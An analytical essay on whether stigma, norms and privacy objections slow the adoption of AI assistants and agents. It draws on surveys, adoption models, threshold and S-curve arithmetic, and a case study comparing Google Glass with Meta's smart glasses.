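# Social acceptability as a brake on the deployment of AI agents

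## What social acceptability means and why forecasts need it

Social acceptability is how far other people think it proper to use a technology, or to expose someone to it. It matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because a system may be able to do much of a job while few people in that job use it. Among medical secretaries in the United States, 16.8 percent use generative AI (software such as ChatGPT, which produces text or images on request) at work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) predicted 61 percent from the tasks in the job. They suspect that confidential data, compliance rules, weak computer skills, weak incentives and fear of liability explain the gap. Their list does not include disapproval of AI, unless one counts the worry about confidential data, which patients may well share. How much of the gap is social therefore remains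 unclear.

### From capability to impact

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform the economy over decades, describe a long causal chain from capability to impact in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Researchers build a model with a new ability (capability), and a company turns it into something people can use (product). People and firms decide to use the product (adoption), and as adoption spreads through a society (diffusion), work, output and daily life change (impact). The law journal Jotwell gives a simple legal example in which a new language model is followed by a research tool that runs on it, and law firms then adopt the tool in large numbers.

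Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide talk on the same thesis, attaches an example, a measuring instrument and a set of speed limits to each stage:

| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Product | AI code editor | Trials of how much the tool helps | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
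| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do and when, so it covers only the top row. Narayanan gives the example that a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. An impact forecast predicts what AI will change in work, output or daily life. It has to reach the bottom row, which requires an assumption about adoption, whether stated or not.

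Narayanan puts norms in the last stage, but they probably matter earlier. A secretary who fears a patient's reaction can decline to use a tool at the early-adoption stage, and a company that expects an outcry can drop a feature before releasing it.

Bick and colleagues write the arithmetic out in a small model. Let $\omega_t$ be the share of all work that task $t$ takes up, $a_t$ the share of workers on that task who use AI for it, and $g_t$ the productivity gain for those who do. Output then rises by

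$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} = \sum_t \omega_t \, a_t \, g_t$$

Suppose a task makes up 2 percent of all work and AI raises productivity on it by half. Total output rises by 1 percent if every worker on the task uses AI, but by only 0.17 percent if 17 percent of them do. A capability forecast can help estimate the productivity gain, $g$, but the share of workers who use AI, $a$, has to come from another source.

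Access is no substitute for $a$ either. In August 2026, 49 percent of US employees told the polling company Gallup that their organization had integrated AI, while 32 percent used it regularly. People can also fail to adopt a product for mundane reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Use jumped once GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically. Shame and privacy concerns seem unlikely to explain this pattern.

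### The basic terms

An AI assistant answers or drafts when asked and leaves the action to the user. For example, a clerk asks a chatbot for a reply to a complaint, edits it and sends it. An AI agent takes steps itself, such as running code, buying or sending, with limited supervision. It could read the same complaint, issue the refund and write to the customer without the clerk's involvement. The line between the two is blurry in practice. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 68 percent of the teams surveyed let their agents run fewer than ten steps before a human intervened. That figure will be out of date, but human supervision matters for acceptability because a customer who gets a bad letter from a supervised system can still find a person who approved it.

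*Towards a Better Understanding of Social Acceptability* (Uhde and Hassenzahl, 2021) gives the example of a phone call from your grandparents. Although the phone is the same each time, the call is welcome at breakfast with the family, out of place during a classical concert, and of no concern to anyone else on a solitary walk. By the same logic, AI note-taking software may be acceptable or unacceptable only in a particular situation, such as a sales call or a grievance hearing.

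In *What is (Un)Acceptable?* (2019), Koelle, Olsson and colleagues propose using "acceptance" for what people accept or have accepted and "acceptability" for what they could accept, though they concede that most writers use the two words interchangeably. Forecasters need to know about acceptability, which is harder to measure.

Stigma is a loss of standing with others that users suffer or expect. For example, a teacher who drafts school reports with a chatbot keeps quiet about it because parents might think less of the reports and of the teacher. Koelle and colleagues note that imagined disapproval can influence whether and where people use a technology just as actual disapproval can, so stigma may affect use even in an office where nobody has ever been criticized for using AI. Stigma may also lead people to hide their use without reducing it, in which case colleagues would underestimate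 how common AI already is.

Privacy resistance means refusing or restricting a technology because of the data it collects or exposes. For example, a patient might ask the doctor to switch off the software that records the consultation, or a clinic might forbid its staff to paste patient records into a chatbot.

### Whose objection it is

Potential users may have their own reasons not to use an AI agent, even when nobody else would know. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), participants rated AI agents with social skills in twelve scenarios. In all twelve, they supported the agents' existence for others far more than they wanted them for themselves, so they were reluctant without disapproving. Habit is another common reason for reluctance. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports on a February 2026 Gallup study of 23,717 US employees. Among those who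 had AI tools available and never used them, 46 percent said they preferred to keep working as they did. But 43 percent said they were ethically opposed to using AI, and such a personal conviction may not soften when the tools improve.

Colleagues, managers and customers influence people differently, because they promote, hire and buy. The standard theory of workplace technology, the Technology Acceptance Model, includes this influence as "subjective norms", meaning whether users think that their peers or managers approve, and as "image", meaning whether the technology carries prestige. Uhde and Hassenzahl object that the model doesn't account for peers who disagree with each other, a common situation for employees, whose managers may want AI when their customers do not. In the Gallup data, 78 percent of employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports AI use were frequent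 users, compared with 44 percent of the rest. Approval surely explains some of that gap, but managers may also push AI hardest in the jobs where it helps most, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two effects.

A bystander is someone affected by another person's use of a technology who did not choose it, such as a colleague whose remarks end up in someone else's AI transcript. Uhde and Hassenzahl criticize researchers for treating bystanders as the user's audience when they are busy with activities of their own. Someone who takes a call in a library annoys the readers mainly because they are trying to concentrate, not because they think the caller looks odd. Bystanders complicate forecasts because they often get no benefit from the technology. A better transcript gives the user a reason to adopt the tool, but it may make the recorded colleague object more.

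### Brakes that look like social resistance

Several other things hold AI back, and low use alone does not reveal which of them is at work.

- Unreliability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even leading AI agents are still unreliable enough to hamper deployment in many contexts. A lawyer who spoke to Fortune (2026) distrusts AI for legal research because it makes up information, even in tools built for lawyers.
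- Cost, which covers licences and computing but also the hours that staff spend learning.
- Integration with existing systems. An agent cannot issue a refund if the billing program gives it no way in.
- Security. A firm may keep an agent away from its mailboxes because an attacker could trick it into leaking them.
- Liability, or who pays when the system gets something wrong.
- Law, from data protection rules to professional codes and statutes on AI itself.

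A rough way to tell social resistance from the other brakes is to imagine the others gone. If the lawyer's tool never invented a case, cost nothing, ran inside the firm's own software and came with insurance, any remaining refusal would be social or plain habit. But the brakes also affect each other. The lawyer worries about judges sanctioning colleagues for false citations, and each sanction probably makes careful users look a little worse too.

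Engineers and managers who deploy AI mostly name practical obstacles. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 38 percent of practitioners rank technical performance, including reliability, as their top priority, against 17 percent for compliance and 3 percent for governance. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) draws on interviews at twelve companies, and in four of them the experimental agents could do more than the company put into production. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of verifying what agents produce, with human review getting harder to scale as output grows. In a McKinsey chart, *Reported challenges in adopting agentic AI, % of respondents*, 31 percent of respondents name talent gaps, 29 percent integration, and 26 percent security, reliability or invented facts. Internal resistance comes last at 16 percent. But the chart groups privacy with regulation and compliance (24 percent)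 and has no category for customers' objections, so 16 percent probably understates social resistance as a whole.

Differences in denominator make these surveys even harder to compare. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports Eurostat figures for 2025 in which only 3.45 percent of EU firms with 50 to 249 employees gave ethical considerations as a reason for not using AI, against 10.51 percent for a lack of expertise. The base includes firms that already use AI and firms that never considered it, which lowers both percentages. AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, uses the same Eurostat data but covers only the 11.1 percent of firms that had considered AI and did not use it. Of those, 70.31 percent cite expertise, 53.61 percent unclear legal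 consequences and 52.72 percent data protection. If the one-to-three ratio of ethics to expertise holds across all firm sizes, a little over a fifth of these firms would cite ethics. That is about half the share of ethical objectors among Gallup's non-users, so firms and employees do seem to differ, but by much less than a comparison of 3 percent with 43 percent suggests.

Law is the brake that overlaps most with social resistance, because a law can make social resistance binding. In the library example, enough people disturbed the readers that the library banned phone calls, and the ban now applies even to a caller who feels no embarrassment. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, however accurate they are. Other laws have little to do with how people feel about AI. Malpractice law, for example, makes doctors liable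 for harm to patients whatever tool they used. A firm that cites "legal uncertainty" in a survey could mean either kind of law. Rules can also help adoption. Gallup found that 68 percent of employees who strongly agreed that their organization had a clear AI policy were frequent users, compared with 47 percent of other employees.

### Delay, ceiling and what forecasters already count

Does resistance delay adoption, or does it cap it? The model that Bick and colleagues use makes the difference fairly exact. A worker takes up AI for a task when the gain exceeds that worker's own cost of adopting, so the adoption rate is the share of workers whose cost lies below the gain:

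$$a_t = F_t(g_t)$$

where $F_t$ is the distribution of costs among people who do the task. The economists have in mind such costs as restrictions on sensitive data or a lack of skill. The risk of looking lazy in front of a manager fits the same slot. Now let AI improve, so that $g$ rises. If everyone's cost is finite, each improvement brings in more people, and resistance only buys time. If some people would refuse at any $g$, adoption levels off at an adoption ceiling, the highest share of possible users that the technology ever reaches.

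The drawbacks of using AI also change, and the social ones depend on what everyone else is doing, which the equation leaves out. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) gave participants invented workplace scenarios and found that choosing AI over a human raised regret on average, but less so when AI use was the prevailing norm. Stigma could therefore fade as more people use AI, or it could equally keep use low in a profession for a long time because nobody wants to go first.

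Some forecasts already allow for resistance, so correcting for it again can count it twice. Bick and colleagues predicted 61 percent adoption among medical secretaries by fitting actual adoption rates across occupations to exposure scores, which estimate the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Their prediction therefore already includes the economy's average resistance of every kind, and the shortfall is in addition to that average. A forecast that extrapolates from the spread of electricity or the internet also includes resistance, because people objected to those too. A forecast that goes straight from benchmark scores to economic output includes none, so the correction there could be large.

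Evidence on both questions comes from different kinds of sources. Theory gives reasons to expect a delay or a ceiling, and the histories of wearables, surveillance technologies and earlier automation show how past objections ended. Experimenters measure how people judge someone who uses AI, pollsters ask what people would permit, and records of use show what people do. Enough time has passed to check old forecasts against what happened.

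## How norms, stigma and privacy objections could delay or limit adoption

### The case for a strong brake

In 2019, some estimates had more than 40 percent of jobs disappearing within a decade or two. In *Putting on the brakes*, a Brookings commentary published that May, Marcus Casey and Sarah Nzau objected that the most prominent forecasters tacitly assumed firms would adopt the technology almost at once. They argued that customers' attitudes, as well as the ordinary costs of switching, would slow adoption.

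In a poll by the motoring organization AAA, more than 70 percent of drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car, up from about 60 percent in 2017. Pew Research Center found that 76 percent of Americans would not want to apply for a job where computer algorithms evaluated the applicants. In Phoenix, people have attacked and vandalized Waymo's self-driving vehicles.

Some of these objections are likely to last longer than others. AAA attributed the rise in fear of self-driving cars to publicity about crashes, so the fear should fade if the cars stop crashing. This is performance-based resistance, which delays adoption until a technology works better or costs less. A job applicant who thinks that only people should judge people may object just as much to an accurate algorithm. This is principle-based resistance, which remains however well the technology works and can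 cap adoption if the objectors have some say. Job applicants mostly don't, because someone who needs work will probably apply anyway and may never learn that software read the application.

Casey and Nzau concluded that AI would not finish transforming the labor market any time soon, but they did not estimate the delay. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made a much more radical argument in 2023. He reasoned that people see harmful things as evil and extend that judgment to anyone who works for, funds or supplies them. If enough people lost their jobs to AI, or if it caused enough sexual or violent scandals, friends and family would shun researchers, investors would sell, and landlords, lawyers and chip suppliers would stay away. Bans would then be easy to pass, as they were for chemical weapons after the First World War. Miller expected job losses to set off such a backlash in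 about 5 to 20 years.

Miller was writing about whether anyone would build human-level AI by 2043, so his argument bears on capability forecasts as well as impact forecasts. It is too early to call him wrong, but much of the visible stigma so far falls on users, and it is far milder than landlords refusing to rent to AI researchers. Belshaw, in *On AI leisuretime 'dependence'*, quotes reporting on online insults such as "sloppers" and "botlickers" for people who rely on ChatGPT, and on escape-room staff who complain that teenagers sneak out their phones to ask it for help. Miller also mentions that Americans gradually lost their moral objection to cannabis from the 1960s on, and legalization followed, which suggests that stigma may not hold back AI permanently.

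Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption, but mostly because of safety and institutions. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they look back at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as criminal risk scores. Most of these still run on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think the main reason is safety, because nobody can anticipate everything a complex model will do once it is in use. For example, the medical records company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

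Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect better models to remove these barriers, because reforming an organization or a law often takes collective action. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost. The example supports their point about slow institutions but has no bearing on stigma, since modern air traffic control carries none. They do include norms in their argument, counting consumer preference and companies' fear of a backlash among the things that will keep AI under tight control. They also call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction, so part of what looks like a forecast is advice.

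*The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption* (2026), a guide for companies from Wharton Human-AI Research at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, states that agents now work and that the main barriers to adopting them are psychological, namely doubt that the agent is competent, lack of trust, and reluctance to hand over control. Worries about control, such as being unable to audit what the agent did, made up 26 percent of the weight in the decision to adopt. Stefano Puntoni, the marketing professor who co-directs the group, gives the examples of letting an agent open sensitive files or make payments.

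"Psychological" is a broad term here. A manager who will not let an agent make payments may have noticed that it makes mistakes, and the practitioners in *Measuring Agents in Production* put technical performance first. None of the three barriers involves other people's opinions. Puntoni gets closer to a social brake in a webinar, *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn't Technology — It's Psychology*, where he says that agents threaten professional identity because they perform tasks that only skilled people used to do. An accountant who feels this has a reason to keep agents out of the office even if the clients are happy with them. The experts the group interviewed include leaders at Google, ServiceNow, Zapier and Workato, which all sell agents or the software to build them, and sellers would rather blame customers' psychology than their own products.

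The Wharton group advises companies to give agents moderate autonomy and have a person approve their actions. If companies follow that advice, resistance will limit how much work each agent does more than it limits how many firms use agents. A firm could count as an adopter even if a clerk had to approve every refund its agent proposed. In the equation from Bick and colleagues, $a$ would still be high, but the productivity gain $g$ would be smaller.

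Privacy objections can have more force than the number of objectors suggests, because one person can often refuse on behalf of a whole room. Suppose that 5 percent of people refuse to let AI software record them, that everyone respects a refusal, and that the refusers are scattered at random. Someone who meets one other person can use the software 95 percent of the time. With eight other people in the room, the chance that nobody refuses is

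$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

so 5 percent of people block a third of such meetings. If 20 percent refuse, the software can run in only 17 percent of them. Real figures would probably be higher, since many people swallow an objection when the boss has already pressed record.

### The case for a weak brake

Scott Alexander, a writer and doctor, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He thinks they look at the most conservative actors, when the most aggressive ones will set the speed of adoption. A hospital needs meetings, a contract, IT experts and training sessions to adopt a sepsis tool, while a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can just ask ChatGPT. He cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI adoption among legal professionals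 rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. He writes that people adopt AI voluntarily, often against company policy.

Counts like these include people who tried the tool once, so they are a poor measure of how much work AI does. But they do show that people may use AI even when their institution disapproves. Alexander adds that scandal may not stop people either. Grok, the chatbot on X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and according to Alexander millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

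Hiding AI use to avoid social disapproval is much easier with assistants than with agents. A lawyer can consult a chatbot at home without anyone knowing, but an agent that issues refunds needs access to the billing system, which someone in the firm has to grant. Some employees will lend an agent their own login, but a firm cannot reorganize a department around software it has not officially approved.

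In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman of the newsletter Second Thoughts makes an argument on behalf of people who expect fast adoption. He suggests that nimble startups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might out-compete everyone more cautious. This argument is strongest where customers want a cheap, quick result and can easily switch. Where customers care how the work gets done, competition discourages adoption. A therapist whose clients hate the idea of AI in the room, for example, would lose them by adopting it. Hospitals rarely go bankrupt because a rival writes its notes faster, so competition could take a very long time to drive adoption there.

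Alexander thinks the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and the military. Engineers at AI companies surely lose no standing by using AI. A forecast of how fast AI will speed up AI research should therefore include almost no social brake, even if a forecast for nursing homes needs a large one.

Companies can also make the decision for people by bundling AI into products and services they already use. In *AI Is Taking Over Hospitals*, excerpted by beSpacific, a hospital pathologist reports getting an email from administrators announcing a new "AI-powered clinical reasoning tool." The pathologist has lost count of how many such tools have arrived, in a workplace that still uses pagers and faxes. When AI is bundled in, people have to actively opt out. A person who would never have bought an AI note-taker may leave one switched on because the setting is hard to find. Still,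 people don't necessarily use the tools they are given, as Gallup's gap between integration and regular use shows.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, suspects that slow diffusion is mostly an excuse people give when a model cannot do a task. He called it "cope" on 13 February 2026 in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a conversation with the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Patel asked Amodei to compare AI with a new employee. An AI can read a firm's entire message archive in minutes, and a firm can copy a model it has already vetted, whereas every human hire is a risk. Yet employers pay humans more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Patel thinks that if AI could really do the work, it would be easier to bring in than people are.

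Amodei answered that diffusion takes time, though AI is spreading much faster than any earlier technology. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which any developer can set up easily but which startups still adopt many months before a large food company does. The large company has to take it through legal, security and compliance checks. Its leaders also have to justify the expense and explain the plan to the people below them, who roll it out to perhaps 3,000 developers.

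Patel's comparison leaves out acceptability. A law firm that hires a trainee does not have to explain the hire to clients, and the trainee can take the blame for a mistake. Amodei also leaves it out, since everything on his list is procedural. His example comes from software developers, who are probably among the least likely to find software improper, so it is weak evidence of how teachers or nurses would see it.

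Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagrees with Patel more strongly than Amodei did. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he predicts that even if companies never released another frontier model, people with ten years to adapt would automate most of today's white-collar digital tasks using existing systems. If missing capability were the whole explanation for slow adoption, adoption would more or less stop without new models. Mowshowitz is probably right that use would keep growing, but he attributes slow adoption to people having barely learned what the tools can do. Like Amodei's account, his explains slow diffusion without stigma.

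### Thresholds and visible use

Newman expects the incentives around AI to change as society becomes more accustomed to it. If use changes norms and norms change use, a small difference at the start could have a large effect. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how this happens in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person joins in once the number of others acting reaches that person's threshold, the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks.

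Suppose each person in an office of 100 will use AI openly only once a certain number of colleagues do, and that these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 starts first, the person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 use AI openly.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still starts using an agent, but nobody is left who needs only one example. Everyone else waits, so participation drops from 100 to 1, although the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. A pollster who measured average attitudes would find the two offices practically identical.

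The stall is just as easy to undo. If one of the two people with threshold 2 is a manager who starts using AI openly anyway, the office has two visible users. The other person with threshold 2 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 3 and the rest of the office. This may be one reason AI use is higher in Gallup's data where managers openly support it.

People can react only to the use they see, so hiding it holds back adoption as much as reluctance does. Suppose that in the original office, where everyone would end up as a user, the person with threshold 1 starts using AI but hides it. Colleagues still see only one user, so the person with threshold 2 never starts. The office stops at two users, although nobody has become more hostile to AI. Fear of disapproval can therefore limit adoption even when people are willing to use the tool, if they are unwilling to say so.

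Better AI should lower thresholds. Suppose that a worker gains $g$ from using AI, pays a personal cost $c$ for learning it, and suffers a stigma of $s$ if nobody else uses it, which shrinks to nothing as the share of visible users $a$ rises to 1. The worker joins when

$$g \geq c + s(1 - a), \quad \text{which means} \quad a \geq 1 - \frac{g - c}{s}$$

In a simple example, a worker would gain $6 a day from using AI, at a personal cost of $2. The stigma is as bad as losing $10 a day if no colleagues use AI openly, and it falls in proportion to the share who do. This worker would wait until 60 percent of colleagues use AI openly. If a better model raised the gain to $9, the worker would wait until 30 percent did, and at $12 the worker would not wait.

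Nobody has measured office workers' thresholds for using AI, so this shows what could happen but not how often it does. Unlike the people in Granovetter's example, most people watch a few colleagues they respect and pay little attention to the total number of users. Someone may also try the tool openly on a whim and restart a stalled chain of adoption. Adoption should stall less often in large groups with many impulsive members than in small, cautious ones. It seems likely to stall in a profession where everyone fears the same disciplinary board.

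### Telling delay from refusal on an S-curve

Adoption of a successful technology usually traces an S-shape, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. The standard formula is the logistic curve

$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - m)}}$$

Here $A(t)$ is the share of possible users who have adopted by year $t$, and $K$ is the adoption ceiling. The midpoint $m$ is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling, and $r$ sets how steeply adoption rises. Adoption takes about $4.4/r$ years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling.

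Resistance can change all three parameters. If some people refuse on principle, $K$ is lower. A security review that delays every purchase by nine months moves $m$ nine months later and changes nothing else. If people hide their use, each user persuades fewer others, which should lower $r$. Halving $r$ from 1 to 0.5 would lengthen the main climb from about 4.4 years to 8.8.

Suppose that $r = 1$ and that resistance takes one of two forms. In the delayed case, almost everyone comes round in the end, but late, with $K$ = 80 percent and $m$ = 5. In the capped case, adoption starts earlier and many people refuse for good, with $K$ = 40 percent and $m$ = 3. At year 4.7 the formula gives

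$$\frac{80}{1 + e^{0.3}} \approx 34 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{40}{1 + e^{-1.7}} \approx 34$$

Adoption in that year is 34 percent in both societies. By year 10, it is about 79 percent in the delayed society and 40 percent in the capped one.

Two surveys would do better than one. At year 4.7 the delayed society is adding almost 20 percentage points a year and the capped society about 5, so a second survey a year later would separate them easily. But this works only because the capped society started early. If it starts later, with $m$ = 4.3, the two look alike for years:

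| Year | Delayed ($K$ = 80%, $m$ = 5) | Capped, early start ($K$ = 40%, $m$ = 3) | Capped, later start ($K$ = 40%, $m$ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 20.0% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| 4.7 | 34.0% | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 40.0% | 39.9% |

Through year 3, the delayed society and the late-starting capped one stay within a point of each other, which is less than the margin of error in most surveys. The reason is in the formula. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is close to

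$$A(t) \approx K e^{-rm} \, e^{rt}$$

Early adoption data can determine the growth rate $r$ and the product $K e^{-rm}$, but not the ceiling $K$ and the timing parameter $m$ separately. A high ceiling reached late and a low ceiling reached sooner can give the same product, so early data cannot distinguish delay from refusal. The ceiling begins to show only when growth starts to slow.

Even a slowdown in AI adoption is ambiguous, because the product keeps changing. The formula holds $K$ fixed, but better AI can raise it, as in the model from Bick and colleagues. Adoption might level off at 40 percent with one generation of agents and climb again with the next. Reluctance that looked principled would then turn out to have been a judgment about quality. If adoption stayed flat through several large improvements, and access and cost were no longer obstacles, refusal on principle would be a much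 better explanation.

Companies that build data centers have to guess $m$ well before such evidence arrives. Amodei told Patel that he was confident about when very powerful AI would exist but much less sure how soon revenue would follow. He thought one or two years was plausible and could imagine five. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, a pace that would have taken it to around $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He said that if he bought enough computing power for that revenue and growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt. Fortune reported that this was why Anthropic was comparatively cautious in its spending.

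## Wearable devices: smartwatches, smart glasses and recording pendants

Google Glass and the smart glasses that Meta developed with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica went on sale to the public about a decade apart. Both have cameras that let the wearer film strangers hands-free. Google stopped selling Glass after 21 months, while Meta's glasses have sold in the millions. Comparing them should show something about how long social disapproval can hold back a device.

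### Google Glass

Google Glass put a small display at the corner of the wearer's right eye. Wearers could search the web, read messages and record video, according to Dezeen's *Google pulls sales of Glass to focus on development*. *Google Introduces "Google Glass" Explorer Edition* states that Google began selling it to selected American "Explorers" on 15 April 2013 for $1,500 and to the general public in May 2014. *Google Glass sales stopping* (2015) reports that Google ended sales in January 2015 and promised a future consumer product. Google's next consumer glasses are due by the end of 2026, almost twelve years after those sales ended.

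The public reaction to Google Glass was hostile. People called wearers "glassholes" (Newcomb, 2015, *From 'Glassholes' to Privacy Issues*). Restaurants, bars and cinemas banned the device, and Google banned it from its own shareholder meetings (Dazed, *Google is ending sales of Glass*). Some of these bans are weak evidence about social acceptability, since cinemas were mainly worried about piracy.

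eWeek's *Looking Back at Google Glass' Abbreviated Career in Tech Spotlight* argues that the insults and bans made some people stop wearing Glass and hurt its sales. McGraw Hill's *Google Says Goodbye to Google Glass* (2023) lists looks and price alongside privacy as reasons it failed. Price must have mattered a lot, because Glass cost $1,500, was unfinished and did little that a phone could not do. But the people who stopped wearing it had already paid, so the price can't explain why they gave it up. They may have found it embarrassing or not very useful, and nobody seems to have counted them.

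The business version of Glass gives a rough test of whether social norms alone held the product back. From 2017 Google sold it to companies whose staff used it to work faster and more safely. In a warehouse the employer pays, nobody minds looking odd, and the people nearby are colleagues who know what the device is for. If social norms had been the only problem, this version should have done very well, but Google dropped it in 2023, eight years after the consumer version. Glass would probably have stayed a niche product even without social objections.

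### What wearers and bystanders mind

Researchers in human-computer interaction were measuring social acceptability before Glass existed. In *Usable Gestures for Mobile Interfaces* (2010), Julie Rico and Stephen Brewster surveyed people about where, and in front of whom, they would be willing to make gestures to control a phone. Both place and audience made a significant difference. In a second study, volunteers repeatedly performed the gestures in several settings, including a busy street. This work measures how embarrassed the user feels, but it can't show what people nearby would object to, because an odd gesture does them no harm.

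For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Tamara Denning, Zakariya Dehlawi and Tadayoshi Kohno interviewed 31 bystanders over 12 café sessions about a pair of glasses in the same room. Most were indifferent or negative. Those who thought the glasses differed from other cameras said that recording was subtler and easier, and that the devices were still rare. Many wanted the wearer to ask permission, and some were interested in technology that would block recording.

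A sample of 31 café customers can't show what share of the public objects, but their reasons help forecast how objections will change. The objection that the glasses are rare should fade as more people buy them, but the objection that they are subtle should grow, because better glasses are smaller and look more normal. In this respect it differs from performance-based resistance.

*All about Acceptability?* (2017), by Marion Koelle and colleagues, tested whether people get used to data glasses by comparing attitudes between 2014 and 2016. With 118 participants, it found no significant improvement, though a sample that small could miss a modest one. Google Glass also went off sale midway through the study, so few participants can have had much chance to get used to it. The paper also surveyed 51 experts, who thought that social acceptability mattered for the time being but that usefulness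 and ease of use would matter more in the long run.

### Glasses that look like glasses

The experts' prediction has held up fairly well. Meta and EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, introduced the Ray-Ban Meta glasses in 2023. The glasses have a camera, microphones, speakers and an AI assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer sees. EssilorLuxottica reported selling 2 million pairs by the end of 2024 and more than 7 million in 2025 alone. In June 2026 the two companies added a line at $299 (PYMNTS, *Meta and EssilorLuxottica Bet on $299 Smart Glasses*, 2026), a fifth of what Glass cost.

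Market researchers disagree about 2026. Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, up 127 percent, with Meta shipping 3.4 million of them, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Counterpoint Research found growth of 263 percent, as Horne (2026) reported in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. Counterpoint puts shipments of glasses without a display, which are nearly the whole market, 258 percent above the first half of 2025 and 22 percent above the second half. If those ratios apply to EssilorLuxottica's 7 million, the first half of 2026 comes to

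$$\frac{7}{\frac{1}{3.58} + \frac{1}{1.22}} \approx 6.4 \text{ million}$$

which is about half as much again as Omdia's figure for the whole market. Sales and shipments are different things, so the match is loose, but anyone quoting a growth rate for smart glasses should know that the estimates are this far apart.

Growth has since slowed. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables, which include its hearing glasses, rose 20 percent in the third quarter of 2026. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* reports that sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year, and that investors had been worrying about privacy. The slowdown may have causes other than social resistance. Cheaper models bring in less revenue per pair, and some buyers may be waiting for Google's glasses. Most of the official action against smart glasses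 also came after the quarter had ended.

People still object to cameras worn on the face. In a January 2026 survey of 2,128 adults by CNIL, France's data protection regulator, 67 percent saw smart glasses as a risk to privacy (*Smart glasses*, 2026). *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* reports on a 2024 Monash University survey of more than 1,000 Australians, in which owners thought the glasses improved their self-image and social ties, while non-users feared privacy breaches and social disruption. Buyers and objectors therefore seem to be largely different people.

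People who wore Google Glass in bars often met objections. Wearers of Meta's smart glasses mostly avoid that stigma because few people can tell what they are wearing. The *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, described the recording as "near invisible" because the glasses are so hard to distinguish from ordinary eyewear. Bystanders who would have told a Glass wearer to take the device off don't know whom to confront, so they can only ask for rules on the glasses.

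### The recording light and what happens without it

Meta's smart glasses have a small light that comes on when the camera records, to alert bystanders. In *Beyond LED Status Lights* (2018), Koelle and colleagues had already suspected that such lights are too hard to notice, understand and trust, and worked with experts on alternatives. Hamburg's privacy regulator took the Ray-Ban Meta glasses apart in 2026 and found the light often too dim to notice, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*. In July Meta announced that recording would stop if someone covered the light. Sellers on Amazon's Indian site still offer stickers to block it, including one advertised for secret recording in business meetings, according to the Taiwanese news article *歐盟發布智慧眼鏡隱私指引 防堵錄影功能侵害民眾權益* (何, 2026).

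In August 2026, Boston police seized a phone and a pair of camera sunglasses from a man whom witnesses accused of filming children at a spray pool. He has pleaded not guilty, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026). People at the pool noticed and confronted him, perhaps partly because he was also using the phone.

Covert recording has reached workplaces too. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia describes a human resources director at a Belgian supermarket chain who named smart glasses as her top issue. Employees, including some from labor unions, were secretly recording meetings and factory floors, then publishing the recordings or using them as leverage. This is only one conversation, but it shows that employers can also be recorded without their consent.

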